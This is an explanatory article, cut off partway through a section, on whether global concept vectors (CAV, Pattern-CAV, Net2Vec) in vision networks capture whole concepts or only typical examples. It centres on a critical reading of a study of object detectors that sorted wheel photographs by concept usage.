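# Do Global Concept Vectors Capture a Concept or Only Its Typical Examples?

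## What is a global concept vector, and what must it do to capture a concept?

A global concept vector is a list of numbers that represents a human concept, such as "wheel" or "striped", inside a trained neural network. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the workings of neural networks understandable to people, compute these vectors from labelled example images. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty such methods, which all aim to find out whether, and how well, a network represents a given concept in its inner layers. Much of the interest comes from safety engineering. For example, a pedestrian detector has an output for "pedestrian" but none for "leg", so an engineer has to look inside it to find out whether it represents legs.

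The vector is global because it is fitted once, on a whole set of images, and has to represent every wheel in every image. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) reported that its vectors for "wheel" seemed to encode wheels of one size, orientation and setting rather than wheels in general. Judging that claim requires knowing how such a vector is made and what it would have to do to count as a vector for wheels.

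### From a photograph to a direction

When VGG16, a widely used image network, processes a photograph of a bicycle leaning against a wall, its first layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a dark-to-light edge at a certain angle. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's channels. Along the way, the channels get smaller and their number grows. By the last group of filtering layers, the photograph has become 512 channels, each a 14 by 14 grid.

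These numbers are the layer's activations, written $a(x) \in \mathbb{R}^{C \times H \times W}$ for an image $x$ and a layer with $C$ channels, height $H$ and width $W$. A single channel's values across all positions show roughly where one pattern occurs. At each position, the 512 channel values together describe one patch of the photograph. If the front wheel is at the lower left, the numbers there describe the wheel and some of the wall and pavement around it, because each position draws on a patch considerably larger than its own cell.

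In the simplest case, a network would have a single channel for "wheel". Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested whether single channels are enough to represent concepts in AlexNet, an older image network. They used Broden, a collection of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a weighted combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel at marking where the concept is for about 76% of concepts, and at detecting whether the image contains it for 88%. Channels also responded to several concepts each. One, for example, was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

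So the usual practice is to look for a concept in a combination of channels. A combination gives each channel $k$ a weight $v_k$, and the weights together form a vector $v$, which one can picture as an arrow in the space of all possible activations. The score of an activation $a$ along that arrow is the dot product

$$v \cdot a = \sum_k v_k\, a_k .$$

A high score should mean "wheel". The methods differ in how they choose the weights.

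### Three ways to choose the weights

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV. The user collects some pictures with wheels and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then looks for a flat boundary (a hyperplane) with the wheel activations on one side and the rest on the other. The CAV is the normal of that boundary: the arrow that points straight out of it towards the wheel side. With a support vector machine, the most common choice of classifier, the fit is

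$$\min_{v,\,b}\ \|v\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i\,\bigl(v \cdot a(x_i) + b\bigr) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every image } x_i ,$$

where $t_i$ is $+1$ for pictures with a wheel and $-1$ for the others, and $b$ shifts the boundary. Small weights correspond to a wide gap between the boundary and the nearest pictures, so the solution is the boundary with the widest gap. Practical versions tolerate a few pictures on the wrong side.

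The labels here apply to whole images and don't mark which part is the wheel, so anything that helps tell the two sets of images apart can influence the vector. Kim and colleagues also flatten the activations into one list. In the VGG16 layer above, that would give a CAV with 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 weights, one for every channel at every position. Motzkus and colleagues instead average over the positions, which leaves one weight per channel.

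With so many weights and so few pictures, many different boundaries can separate the two groups. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted classifiers for 148 concepts in a late layer of the network ResNet50, each on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. Every classifier separated its training pictures perfectly. When one boundary does that, a slightly tilted one usually does too, so the boundary found depends on the type of classifier and even on the numerical procedure that fits it.

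Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, turn the problem round. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. Their Pattern-CAV predicts the activations from the label, which comes down to measuring how much each activation changes, on average, when the label changes:

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[a, t]}{\sigma_t^2} .$$

The numerator is the covariance of activations and labels, and the denominator is the variance of the labels. For yes-or-no labels the formula simplifies a great deal. Suppose a share $p$ of the images contain a wheel, with $t = 1$ for those and $t = 0$ for the rest. The covariance works out as $p(1-p)(\bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-})$, where $\bar a^{+}$ and $\bar a^{-}$ are the mean activations with and without wheels. The variance is $p(1-p)$. The common factor cancels, leaving

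$$v_{\text{pat}} = \bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-} .$$

In activation space, then, the Pattern-CAV is the average picture with a wheel minus the average picture without one.

A classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose a layer has only two channels. The first goes up by 1 when there is a wheel, but it also picks up glare from the sun. The second picks up only the same glare. Glare is equally common with and without wheels, so the difference of means is $(1, 0)$, which is what a wheel does to the activations. A classifier can detect wheels better by subtracting the second channel from the first, because that removes the glare. Its weights are then $(1, -1)$, which is 45 degrees away from the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues call signals like the glare "distractors", and they prove for a two-dimensional case of this sort that both logistic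 regression and support vector machines favour the tilted vector. The tilted vector is better for detecting the concept, while the difference of means better describes what the concept does inside the network.

Pahde and colleagues then checked this on real networks. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and took the change in activations between the same image with and without the concept as the true direction. In all the convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three of their controlled datasets, the Pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector, although the classifier's vector was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Kim and colleagues use a CAV to measure how much a network's output changes when the activations move a little way along it, so the measurement will be wrong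 if the CAV points in the wrong direction. In another two-dimensional test, Pahde and colleagues built a model that ignores the concept, so the correct sensitivity was zero. The Pattern-CAV gave zero, but the classifier's CAV gave a sensitivity that depended on the direction of the noise.

The Pattern-CAV subtracts one mean from the other, which removes only what is equally common in both sets of pictures. If the wheels mostly appear on roads and the other pictures mostly show kitchens and dogs, the road does not cancel, and the vector partly represents roads.

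Net2Vec, the method of Fong and Vedaldi, tackles this by using more detailed labels. Each training image comes with a concept mask that marks the pixels belonging to a wheel. The method has one weight $w_k$ per channel and applies the same weights at every position of the grid:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\!\left( \sum_{k} w_k \, \mathbb{1}\bigl[A_k(x) > T_k\bigr] \right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

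Here $A_k(x)$ is the grid of channel $k$, and $T_k$ is a threshold that the channel exceeds at 0.5% of positions across the dataset. The bracket is 1 where the channel is unusually active and 0 elsewhere. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted mask. Training adjusts the weights to make the predicted and true masks match as closely as possible at each pixel, and it counts the concept's own pixels more when the concept takes up little of the image.

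With masks, the road around a wheel counts as "not wheel", so relying on background that could help a CAV should make the fit worse. This advantage is only partial, because Motzkus and colleagues point out that masks direct the fit to where the concept is but don't guarantee that the vector encodes the concept's meaning. For example, a channel that responds to dark round things near the ground would help mark the wheels in most street scenes but would be useless for a wheel on a workshop wall.

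### Comparing masks and comparing vectors

Intersection over union, or IoU, measures how well a predicted mask fits the true one. It is the area that the two masks share, divided by the area that they cover together. If the true wheel has 400 pixels, the prediction has 400 and 200 of them coincide, the IoU is 200/600, or about 0.33. For a whole set of images, Fong and Vedaldi add up the areas before dividing:

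$$\text{IoU}_{\text{set}} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|} ,$$

with $L(x)$ the true mask. This pooling has a side effect that bears on narrow vectors. Suppose a vector marks one wheel of 10,000 pixels perfectly and misses ten wheels of 100 pixels each. Its pooled IoU is 10,000/11,000, or 0.91, although it has failed on ten images out of eleven. Fong and Vedaldi also report the IoU image by image, and there they found that the best single channel for "dog" or "train" scored zero on many pictures that the pooled figure had hidden.

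Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them and disregards their length:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} .$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Related concepts should have somewhat similar vectors. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair, whose CAVs are often far from perpendicular. A vector's neighbours are therefore a clue to what it encodes. Fong and Vedaldi list the neighbours of some concepts, including "wheel". They fitted two sets of vectors in the same layer of AlexNet, one to masks and one to whole-image labels.

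| Nearest to "wheel", fitted to masks | Cosine | Nearest to "wheel", fitted to whole images | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | 0.86 | headlight | 0.66 |
| motorbike | 0.66 | car | 0.53 |
| carriage | 0.54 | bicycle | 0.52 |
| wheelchair | 0.53 | road | 0.51 |
| water wheel | 0.48 | licence plate | 0.49 |

Everything in the first list is a wheel or has wheels. The second list includes headlights, roads and licence plates, which have no wheels but appear in the same photographs as them. The network is the same in both cases, so this difference comes from how the vectors were fitted. The first list is better, but still open to doubt. Cosines alone cannot show whether the similarity of 0.86 to "bicycle" only reflects that a bicycle's mask includes its wheels, or whether the vector is skewed towards bicycle wheels in particular.

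### What would count as capturing "wheel"

People do not treat all instances of a concept alike, so it would be odd to require a vector to do so. On the classical theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes, a concept is a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, such as being unmarried and a man for "bachelor". The psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed instead that people sort things by a prototype, the properties that members of a category typically have. A penguin has enough of these properties to count as a bird, though an untypical one. On Smith and Medin's exemplar theory, people store a few actual instances, such as a metal spoon and a wooden one, and compare new things with those. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people are slower and less accurate with untypical members, and researchers now largely accept that prototypes,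 exemplars and theoretical knowledge all play a role.

A concept vector could likewise work in one of three ways. It could act like a single stored example, giving high scores to near-copies of one kind of picture and low scores to all other wheels. It could act like a prototype, giving its highest scores to ordinary car wheels seen from the side and lower scores to cartwheels or wheels seen edge-on. Or it could be general, giving much the same score to wheels of any type. The comparison with prototypes is a little loose, even for the Pattern-CAV, which is built from averages. A prototype is a point, and things resemble it less the further they are from it, whereas the dot product keeps rising along a vector's direction, so some pictures will score higher than the average wheel.

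A prototype-like vector can give typical examples higher scores and still pick out every example of the concept, provided that the lowest-scoring example scores above the highest-scoring non-example. Suppose large side-on wheels score 0.9, small tilted wheels 0.4, and everything that is not a wheel below 0.1. That vector separates all the wheels from everything else. If headlights scored 0.5, it would not, because they would score higher than small tilted wheels.

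Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, supply definitions that make this precise enough to test. Their starting point is that a concept vector should give every image with the concept a higher score than every image without it:

$$v \cdot a^{+} > v \cdot a^{-} .$$

The inequality must hold for every wheel, including tractor wheels and pram wheels, and not only for the kinds that dominate the example images. This requirement is called coverage, and an average over a test set can hide a failure to meet it, as the pooled IoU does.

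A second demand is that the vector should be indifferent to size, orientation, position and surroundings. Nicolson and colleagues define the failure for position. A vector is spatially dependent if images with the concept at one location always score higher than images with the concept at another:

$$v \cdot a^{+}_{\mu_1} > v \cdot a^{+}_{\mu_2} ,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two locations. Such a vector means "striped, on the right of the image" rather than "striped". The same inequality works as a test for other properties if $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ stand for large and small wheels, or for wheels on roads and wheels indoors. Taken alone, though, it is too severe for the present purpose. It would catch the harmless vector in the invented example, where large wheels outscore small ones and both stay clear of everything else. A preference for large wheels does damage when it pushes small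 wheels down among the headlights.

Finally, the vector should not respond to things that merely accompany the concept. Nicolson and colleagues say that a vector for one concept is entangled with a second concept if it also ranks every image with the second concept above every image without the second concept. Their example is a vector labelled "striped" that also encodes "red". Some overlap is legitimate, because a vector for "wheel" should respond to pictures of bicycles. A useful test comes from Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, who count a feature as spuriously correlated with a concept if it helps to predict the concept but is not causally necessary for it. By this test, a vector for "wheel" should not respond to an empty road, because a wheel does not need a road to be a wheel.

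All these definitions apply to every image, and no real vector will meet them exactly. Nicolson and colleagues note that the classifiers behind CAVs typically reach an accuracy of 80 to 95%. In practice, how well a vector meets the definitions depends on how many kinds of wheel it misses, how far the score falls as the wheel shrinks or turns, and how high the score is for an empty road.

### Why a vector might come out narrow

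Suppose a vector for "wheel" fails these tests and responds well only to large car wheels seen from the side. The cause could lie in any of three places.

One is the network's own representation. The network may never have formed a general notion of wheels, or it may encode one in a way that no single direction can express. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) describes an intermediate possibility, in which a network splits what people call "car" into sub-concepts such as near cars and distant cars. Each sub-concept may have its own direction, in which case any single vector for "car" is a compromise. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that a complete lack of linear information about a concept is easy to notice because the classifier performs badly. A partial lack is harder to notice, because a vector that covers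 the common kinds of wheel can do well on a test set in which those kinds are also common.

The example images are another candidate. Their influence is easiest to see in the Pattern-CAV. If nine in ten of the wheels in the example set are side-on and the rest are edge-on, then

$$\bar a^{+} = 0.9\,\bar a_{\text{side}} + 0.1\,\bar a_{\text{edge}} ,$$

and the vector is mostly a vector for side-on wheels, even if the network handles both kinds equally well. The pictures also bring their surroundings with them. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) tested more than 50 concepts in seven networks and found that vectors of the Net2Vec type frequently capture background, which the example images leave mostly uncontrolled. Kim and colleagues came across a milder case. They trained a CAV on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of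 stripes, and the top three were pinstripes, quite possibly because of the suits. The pictures without the concept matter as well. In a skin-cancer application, Nicolson and colleagues found that a different choice of negative examples could substantially change what a CAV means.

Finally, the narrowness may come from the fitting method. A classifier adjusts its vector to cancel distractors, and the vector for "wheel" moved towards headlights when fitted with whole-image labels but towards bicycles when fitted with masks. Some of the narrowing is common to all global methods, because a single vector has to average over its examples. Mikriukov and colleagues report that training on only 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller sub-concepts, so they fit a separate, local vector to each image.

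The causes call for different remedies, and only the first is a fact about the network. A detector that does not represent wheels in general may be unsafe on the road. If a vector is narrow because of its example images, the remedy is to collect better ones. An experimenter must change one thing at a time to tell the causes apart. If more varied pictures produce a broader vector in the same network, the network already had the broader representation. If two methods disagree on the same pictures and network, at least one of the vectors depends partly on its method. If vectors stay narrow across varied pictures and several methods, that suggests the network is the cause. However, the CAV, the Pattern-CAV and Net2Vec all represent a concept as a single direction, so their agreement cannot rule out that the network represents wheels in general in some other form.

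## What did the study of the wheel concept find?

The finding about wheels was a by-product. Motzkus and colleagues, three of whom worked for the car supplier Continental, wanted a tool for testing object detectors in safety-critical uses such as automated driving. They presented it at a conference on explainable AI in Malta in July 2024. The tool estimates how much a detector used a given concept in a single photograph, and where. They noticed the wheel finding when they sorted photographs by this estimate, and they discuss it in one paragraph of their results and part of an appendix on limitations. How much the finding proves depends on what the estimate measures.

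### From a detection back to the pixels

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a photograph and gives each box a class, such as "car", with a score. To find out which pixels produced a score, Motzkus and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it as a way of dividing a network's output among its inputs. The procedure starts with the whole score at the output and works backwards. At each layer it divides what has arrived among the units of the layer below, and the total should stay the same all the way down:

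$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{j} R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i} R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{pixels}} R_p .$$

The $R$ stands for relevance, Bach and colleagues' name for this kind of attribution. A unit or pixel has a positive value if it contributed evidence for the class and a negative value if it contributed evidence against it.

The division follows what each unit contributed when the network processed the photograph. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ above it, its contribution was $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and

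$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

Suppose a unit with an attribution of 10 received 3 from one unit below it and 1 from another. Dividing the 10 in proportion to these contributions gives the two units 7.5 and 2.5. But if the contributions had opposite signs and nearly cancelled, such as 6 and −5.9, the same formula would give 600 and −590. These still add up to 10, but they are useless as a measure of importance.

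Bach and colleagues give two remedies. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the numbers from becoming very large. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ it leaves out the negative ones, so the example would give 10 and 0. Motzkus and colleagues used the epsilon rule near the output and the alpha-beta rule with those settings in the lower layers. They took this combination from work on image classifiers because no best practice exists for detectors. The choice of rule affects the result. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than one algorithm, and they point out that procedures with different results can satisfy those constraints.

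A detector can produce many detections in a single photograph, so one also has to decide which output to explain. Motzkus and colleagues offer three starting points: one detection, a selection of objects, or all the positive outputs together, which covers the processing of the whole photograph.

### The projection onto the concept vector

For a bicycle, ordinary LRP highlights the whole bicycle. To isolate the wheels, Motzkus and colleagues interrupt the backward pass at one layer. They write the network as $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ leads from the pixels to the chosen layer and $h$ from there to the output. Running LRP through $h$ gives an attribution $R^h$ for every channel at every position of that layer. They then project it onto a concept vector $v$ that they have fitted beforehand,

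$$R^h_{\text{CAV}} = R^h \cdot v ,$$

and LRP carries the result on through $g$ to the pixels. The outcome is a map of the photograph that should show only the pixels that mattered by way of the concept. Motzkus and colleagues describe the projection as a filter for removing non-concept information. It discards part of the attribution, so the totals before and after it no longer match.

The formula doesn't fully specify how to continue LRP, because a dot product gives one number per position and LRP needs one per channel. One could multiply each channel's attribution by that channel's weight in $v$, or project the attribution onto $v$. If only one channel has a non-zero weight in $v$, both options keep that channel and delete the others. An earlier method, concept relevance propagation, does the same, and Motzkus and colleagues call it a special case of theirs. For any other vector, the two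 options give different results.

The same gap affects concept usage, the quantity behind the wheel finding. Motzkus and colleagues explain in words that they compare a layer's attribution with and without the projection and take the ratio. They give no formula. The difference can be large enough to change the order of two photographs. Take a layer with two channels and the vector $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$:

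| Possible formula for concept usage | Photograph A, attribution (3, 1) | Photograph B, attribution (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the component along $v$, divided by the length of the whole attribution | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sum of the weighted attributions, divided by the sum of the attributions | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Photograph A ranks ahead under one formula and far behind under the other. Anyone repeating the sorting would have to choose a formula and decide how to add up the grid positions.

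However it is calculated, concept usage is better suited to comparing photographs for one concept, as Motzkus and colleagues did, than to dividing a detection among concepts. A usage of 0.3 for "wheel" does not mean that wheels account for 30% of a detection. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which presents a related method for image classifiers, explains that attributions for related concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap, so they can't be added up into a breakdown of the prediction.

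### The detectors, the concepts and the vectors

Motzkus and colleagues tested two common object detectors, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), whose lower part is a VGG network, and Faster R-CNN, which is built on a ResNet. Both had already been trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The concept vectors came from the training part of Broden, the dataset Fong and Vedaldi had used for Net2Vec. The detectors had not been trained on Broden, but they detected COCO's kinds of object well in Broden's pictures.

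Motzkus and colleagues favoured concepts with many validation images, and they kept only those for which a classifier could tell pictures with the concept from pictures without it more than 85% of the time. They wanted both parts of objects, such as eyes and wheels, and things that belong to no particular object, such as clouds and water. They picked at random from the remaining candidates. The wheel vector met the 85% condition, so it was not an obvious failure, and if it was narrow, the usual test had not revealed this.

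They fitted CAVs, Net2Vec vectors, Pattern-CAVs and a simplified version of the Pattern-CAV. The formulas they give for the last two differ only by a constant factor, so the vectors point in the same direction. The similar localisation scores they report for these two therefore count as a single result.

For the CAV and the Pattern-CAV they averaged over positions, which saves computing time but has a side effect on size. Suppose the wheel in picture $i$ covers a share $s_i$ of the grid and changes the activations there by $d_i$. Averaged over the whole grid, the change is only $s_i d_i$. With $N$ pictures of wheels, the Pattern-CAV is then roughly

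$$v_{\text{pat}} \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, d_i \;+\; (\text{difference between the backgrounds}) .$$

A wheel that fills 20% of the picture counts as much as twenty wheels that fill 1% each. If large and small wheels change the activations in different ways, the vector will mostly represent the large ones, even if the collection has equal numbers of both. Small wheels also contribute only a weak signal to a CAV fitted to the same averages.

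### The sorted wheels

Motzkus and colleagues sorted photographs by their concept usage for "wheel" in SSD's feat.21 layer, using the different kinds of vector. They found that photographs with similar usage showed wheels of similar size in similar contexts (orientation and type of vehicle). Net2Vec tended to favour larger wheels.

From this they concluded that it "seems questionable" whether global concept vectors can encode a concept's meaning, because the fitted vector "rather learns single illustrations of the concept" that are alike in size, orientation and context. In the appendix they give a more cautiously worded example: the vector might best encode a medium-sized wheel on a bicycle seen from the side, and might not include the small wheels of a plane or an office chair, which can point in any direction.

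When Motzkus and colleagues write that the wheel vector "learns single illustrations", they suggest that it covers a limited range of wheels and works on new examples within that range, not that it memorises its training pictures. A vector that had memorised them would score well on those pictures and poorly on new ones of the same sort. They report accuracy on held-out pictures, and the wheel vector passed the 85% condition, so it carries over to wheels that it was not fitted on. It also has only one weight per channel and no information about position, so it could hardly store a photograph.

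They also give a cause for Net2Vec's preference for large wheels. The method learns from coarse concept masks, in which a small wheel nearly disappears. On a 14 by 14 grid, for example, a wheel one-twentieth as wide as the photograph is narrower than a single cell. If this explanation is right, the preference comes from the fitting method, and the detector might still represent small wheels well.

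Motzkus and colleagues made this observation by looking at pictures. They inspected at least ten concepts and at least ten pictures of each, but they show the sorting only for "wheel" in feat.21. They did not measure the wheels' sizes or angles and correlate them with usage, nor did they take one wheel and change only its size or its angle.

Without such a change, we can't tell the three properties apart, because they occur together in ordinary photographs. People usually photograph bicycles from the side, so bicycle wheels tend to be round, fairly large and on a bicycle. Plane wheels are small. A vector that responded only to size would therefore also sort the photographs by vehicle, and vice versa.

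Any score would also produce some grouping, because two nearly identical photographs produce nearly identical activations, and so nearly identical usage, whichever vector one chooses. Even a vector that treated all wheels almost equally would put them in some order, often with look-alikes side by side. The evidence of a preference is how far usage falls from one end of the row to the other. The sorting includes no pictures without wheels, so it can't show whether the vector fails to tell wheels from other things.

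### Do the maps fall on the concept?

Concept usage is only worth interpreting if the projected attribution relates to wheels. The maps from SSD's layer feat.19 were encouraging, since the ordinary LRP map covered whole vehicles and the projected map concentrated on their wheels. However, maps from the CAV and Net2Vec changed considerably from layer to layer, though they were well targeted in the right layer. The Pattern-CAV's maps changed little but were more scattered and included things other than the concept.

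To put a number on this, Motzkus and colleagues calculated how much of the positive attribution falls inside the area that Broden marks as the concept:

$$\mu_c = \frac{CR^{+}_{\text{in}}}{CR^{+}_{\text{total}}} .$$

A score of 1 means that all of the attribution falls on the wheels. The score does not correct for the wheel's size, so attribution spread evenly over the photograph would score 0.2 for a wheel that fills a fifth of it and 0.01 for one that fills a hundredth. Comparing vectors for the same concept is therefore safer than comparing vectors for different concepts.

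They ran this test on SSD for "ear", "eye", "plant" and "wheel", and on Faster R-CNN for "eye" and "wheel". In its best layer, Net2Vec scored highest for most concepts, which they note is unsurprising because Net2Vec learns from masks and the test compares the maps with masks. The Pattern-CAV scored much lower in most layers. Its maps tended to include other parts of the object, as well as background that correlated with the concept. The exception was "plant", for which the Pattern-CAV did best and neither the CAV nor Net2Vec found a good vector.

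For Net2Vec, the layers where the fitted vectors had a high IoU also had good localisation scores. For the CAV, classification accuracy was not related to localisation in this way, so a layer could separate pictures with and without the concept and still give a map that missed it. This difference is partly expected, because IoU and localisation both measure agreement with a mask, whereas accuracy concerns whole pictures. It still matters, because Motzkus and colleagues used accuracy to choose their concepts. The different kinds of vector localised the concept best in the same range of layers, which Motzkus and colleagues take as a sign that the detector encodes the concept there.

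They also tested whether the maps reflect what the detector does. They removed pixels from a photograph, starting with those the map ranked most important, and tracked the score of one detected object. If the map is right, the score should drop quickly. For both "eye" and "wheel", it dropped much faster than when they removed pixels at random. Random removal is an easy standard to beat, however, because most of the pixels removed are sky and road, while removal guided by any map that highlights the vehicle starts with the vehicle.

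The Pattern-CAV did especially well on this test, although it had done poorly on localisation. Motzkus and colleagues suggest that it encodes more context and so highlights pixels that matter to the detection generally. A map can therefore score well on the removal test by including whatever pixels the detector uses, whether or not they belong to the concept. Net2Vec matched the early drop in the object's score, but the score then stayed higher, most clearly in feat.17, where the method had found no suitable vector. In other layers, Net2Vec gave negative attribution to parts of the object outside the concept, so empty areas of the photograph ranked above those parts. Removing these empty areas had little effect on the object's score.

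In a further version, they tracked concept usage during the removal. The share of attribution outside the concept direction rose towards 1, so usage fell towards zero, most steeply in the first steps. The map and the usage figure are therefore consistent with each other. But both come from the same projection onto the same vector, so they would also agree if the vector represented "bicycle wheel from the side" or "dark round thing". These tests show that the attribution is connected to the detector's output and, in good layers, to the wheels, but they don't show how many kinds of wheel the vector covers.

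### Surfboards, skis and people

Motzkus and colleagues then moved from parts to objects that often appear with people in COCO. A detector could learn to use these objects as evidence for a person. They fitted Net2Vec vectors for several of these objects and looked at single detections of "person" in SSD's feat.21. With the vector for "surfboard", the positive attribution for the person lay clearly on the surfboard. They show the same for skis and a stop sign.

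The surfboard vector correctly picked out the surfboard within an attribution that started from a person. But the detector itself appears to depend on context, because it uses surfboards as evidence for people. If a detector links wheels and roads in the same way, a vector for "wheel" may partly encode roads even when its example images and fitting method are sound.

The evidence is a few chosen photographs, with no count of how often the effect occurs. Motzkus and colleagues also don't report covering the surfboard to see whether the score for "person" falls. The general pattern is still plausible, because others have found it in other systems. Bach and colleagues applied LRP to an older kind of image classifier and found that blue sky seemed to contribute to the class "airplane". In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection*, Dreyer (2023) calculated context scores,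 which measure how much a network uses a concept for the background rather than for the object. Such scores could be used to estimate how common the surfboard effect is.

### Why low usage need not mean a missed wheel

Concept usage depends on both how strongly the wheel activates the vector's direction and how much the detection relies on that direction compared with everything else. Low concept usage alone therefore does not show that the vector fails to encode that kind of wheel, though Motzkus and colleagues take it as a sign of this. To separate the two factors, suppose a layer has one channel for wheels and one for the rest of the object, so that the ideal wheel vector is $v = (1, 0)$, and the detector's output is a weighted sum of the two channels. LRP then assigns each channel a relevance equal to its activation times its output weight.

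| Detection | Activations (wheel, rest) | Output weights | Score of the wheel vector | Attribution | Concept usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 1) | 0.67 |
| Plane | (2, 6) | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 6) | 0.25 |
| Person on a bicycle | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 0 |

The vector gives the wheel the same score in all three cases, but usage ranges from 0.67 to zero. Usage is low for the plane because wings and fuselage provide most of the evidence, and it is zero for the person because the "person" output does not depend on wheels.

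This could explain much of the sorting even if the vector is not narrow. Wheels make up a large part of a bicycle, a small part of a plane and a very small part of an office chair. A wheel seen from the side also covers more of the picture than the same wheel seen edge-on. So a fully general vector could still yield high usage for bicycles from the side and low usage for planes and office chairs, which is close to the pattern Motzkus and colleagues describe. They add in their appendix that wheels outside the vector's range produce poor maps. Poor maps would fit a narrow vector, but they are ambiguous in the same way, because the maps also start from what the detection relied on.

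A more direct test of coverage would ignore the detector's output and compare the vector's score $v \cdot a$ at the positions of each wheel with the highest score anywhere else in the photograph. If small and tilted wheels pass this test but their usage is low, the detection relied on other things.

The study's evidence is strongest for wheel size. The sorted pictures suggest a preference for large wheels, and there is also reason to expect one, because Net2Vec uses coarse masks and the CAV and Pattern-CAV average over positions. For orientation and vehicle type, the only evidence is the visual impression from the pictures. The known mechanisms are part of how the vectors are fitted, and they are little evidence about the detector itself.

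The design also cannot separate the network's effect on the vectors from that of the example images. Motzkus and colleagues compared several fitting methods and two detectors, but they fitted all the vectors to the same collection of photographs, so any imbalance among Broden's wheels would affect every method. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* can separate the two effects for backgrounds, because it fits vectors to objects on randomised backgrounds and tests them on controlled ones. An equivalent experiment for wheels would fit vectors to a balanced set of sizes and angles.

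### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the sorting experiment. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) review the field in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* and cite the wheel study once, as an example of combining concepts with attribution, which their review leaves aside. They don't mention its finding about size and orientation, but they argue for much the same conclusion on other grounds. They write that a single vector is too simple for larger detectors, because concepts there spread out unevenly in activation space, overlap with one another and break up into sub-concepts. They also ask whether an object's representation changes along a straight line as the object gradually rotates, which the sorting experiment doesn't answer.

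The evidence for sub-concepts comes largely from Mikriukov's own research. Mikriukov and colleagues examined how their local concept vectors are distributed in six networks and on three datasets. Local vectors let researchers look for groups of instances directly, rather than infer them from what a particular detection needs. Mikriukov defended a dissertation on concept-based methods for verifying vision networks in March 2026, according to Anhalt University of Applied Sciences' *Doctoral Thesis with Flying Colors* (2026). The dissertation distinguishes, among other things, between cars seen from the front and cars seen from the side, a difference in orientation like the one Motzkus and colleagues thought they saw in wheels. This is related support from a different method, but not from an independent group, because Mikriukov co-authored the wheel study.

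*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) shows a similar problem in transformers, a newer type of network. It compares attribution based on a global concept vector with attribution based on "SuperActivators", the places in an input where the concept signal is exceptionally strong. In one COCO photograph, the global vector for "TV" also highlighted books. In another, the vector for "food" gave high scores to the background as well as to the bananas and oranges. The SuperActivators marked the television and the fruit precisely. These pictures were also selected, and they show attribution extending to neighbouring things, but not whether the global vector for "TV" misses small televisions or televisions seen from the side.

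## Do size, orientation and position affect how a concept vector works?

Size, orientation and vehicle type varied together in the wheel photographs that Motzkus and colleagues sorted, so separating their effects requires experiments that change one property at a time. Researchers have done roughly that for size and position, but existing experiments don't quite test the effect of orientation.

### Body parts near and far

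*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) tested the effect of size three years before the wheel study. The concern was safety, because a network might represent legs well at one distance from the camera and badly at others.

Schwalbe fitted vectors for "leg", "arm", "foot", "hand" and "eye" in AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN, a larger network that detects and outlines objects. The pictures came from COCO, which includes the positions of people's joints. Schwalbe used these positions to make concept masks, drawing a line along each arm and leg and a dot on each foot, hand and eye.

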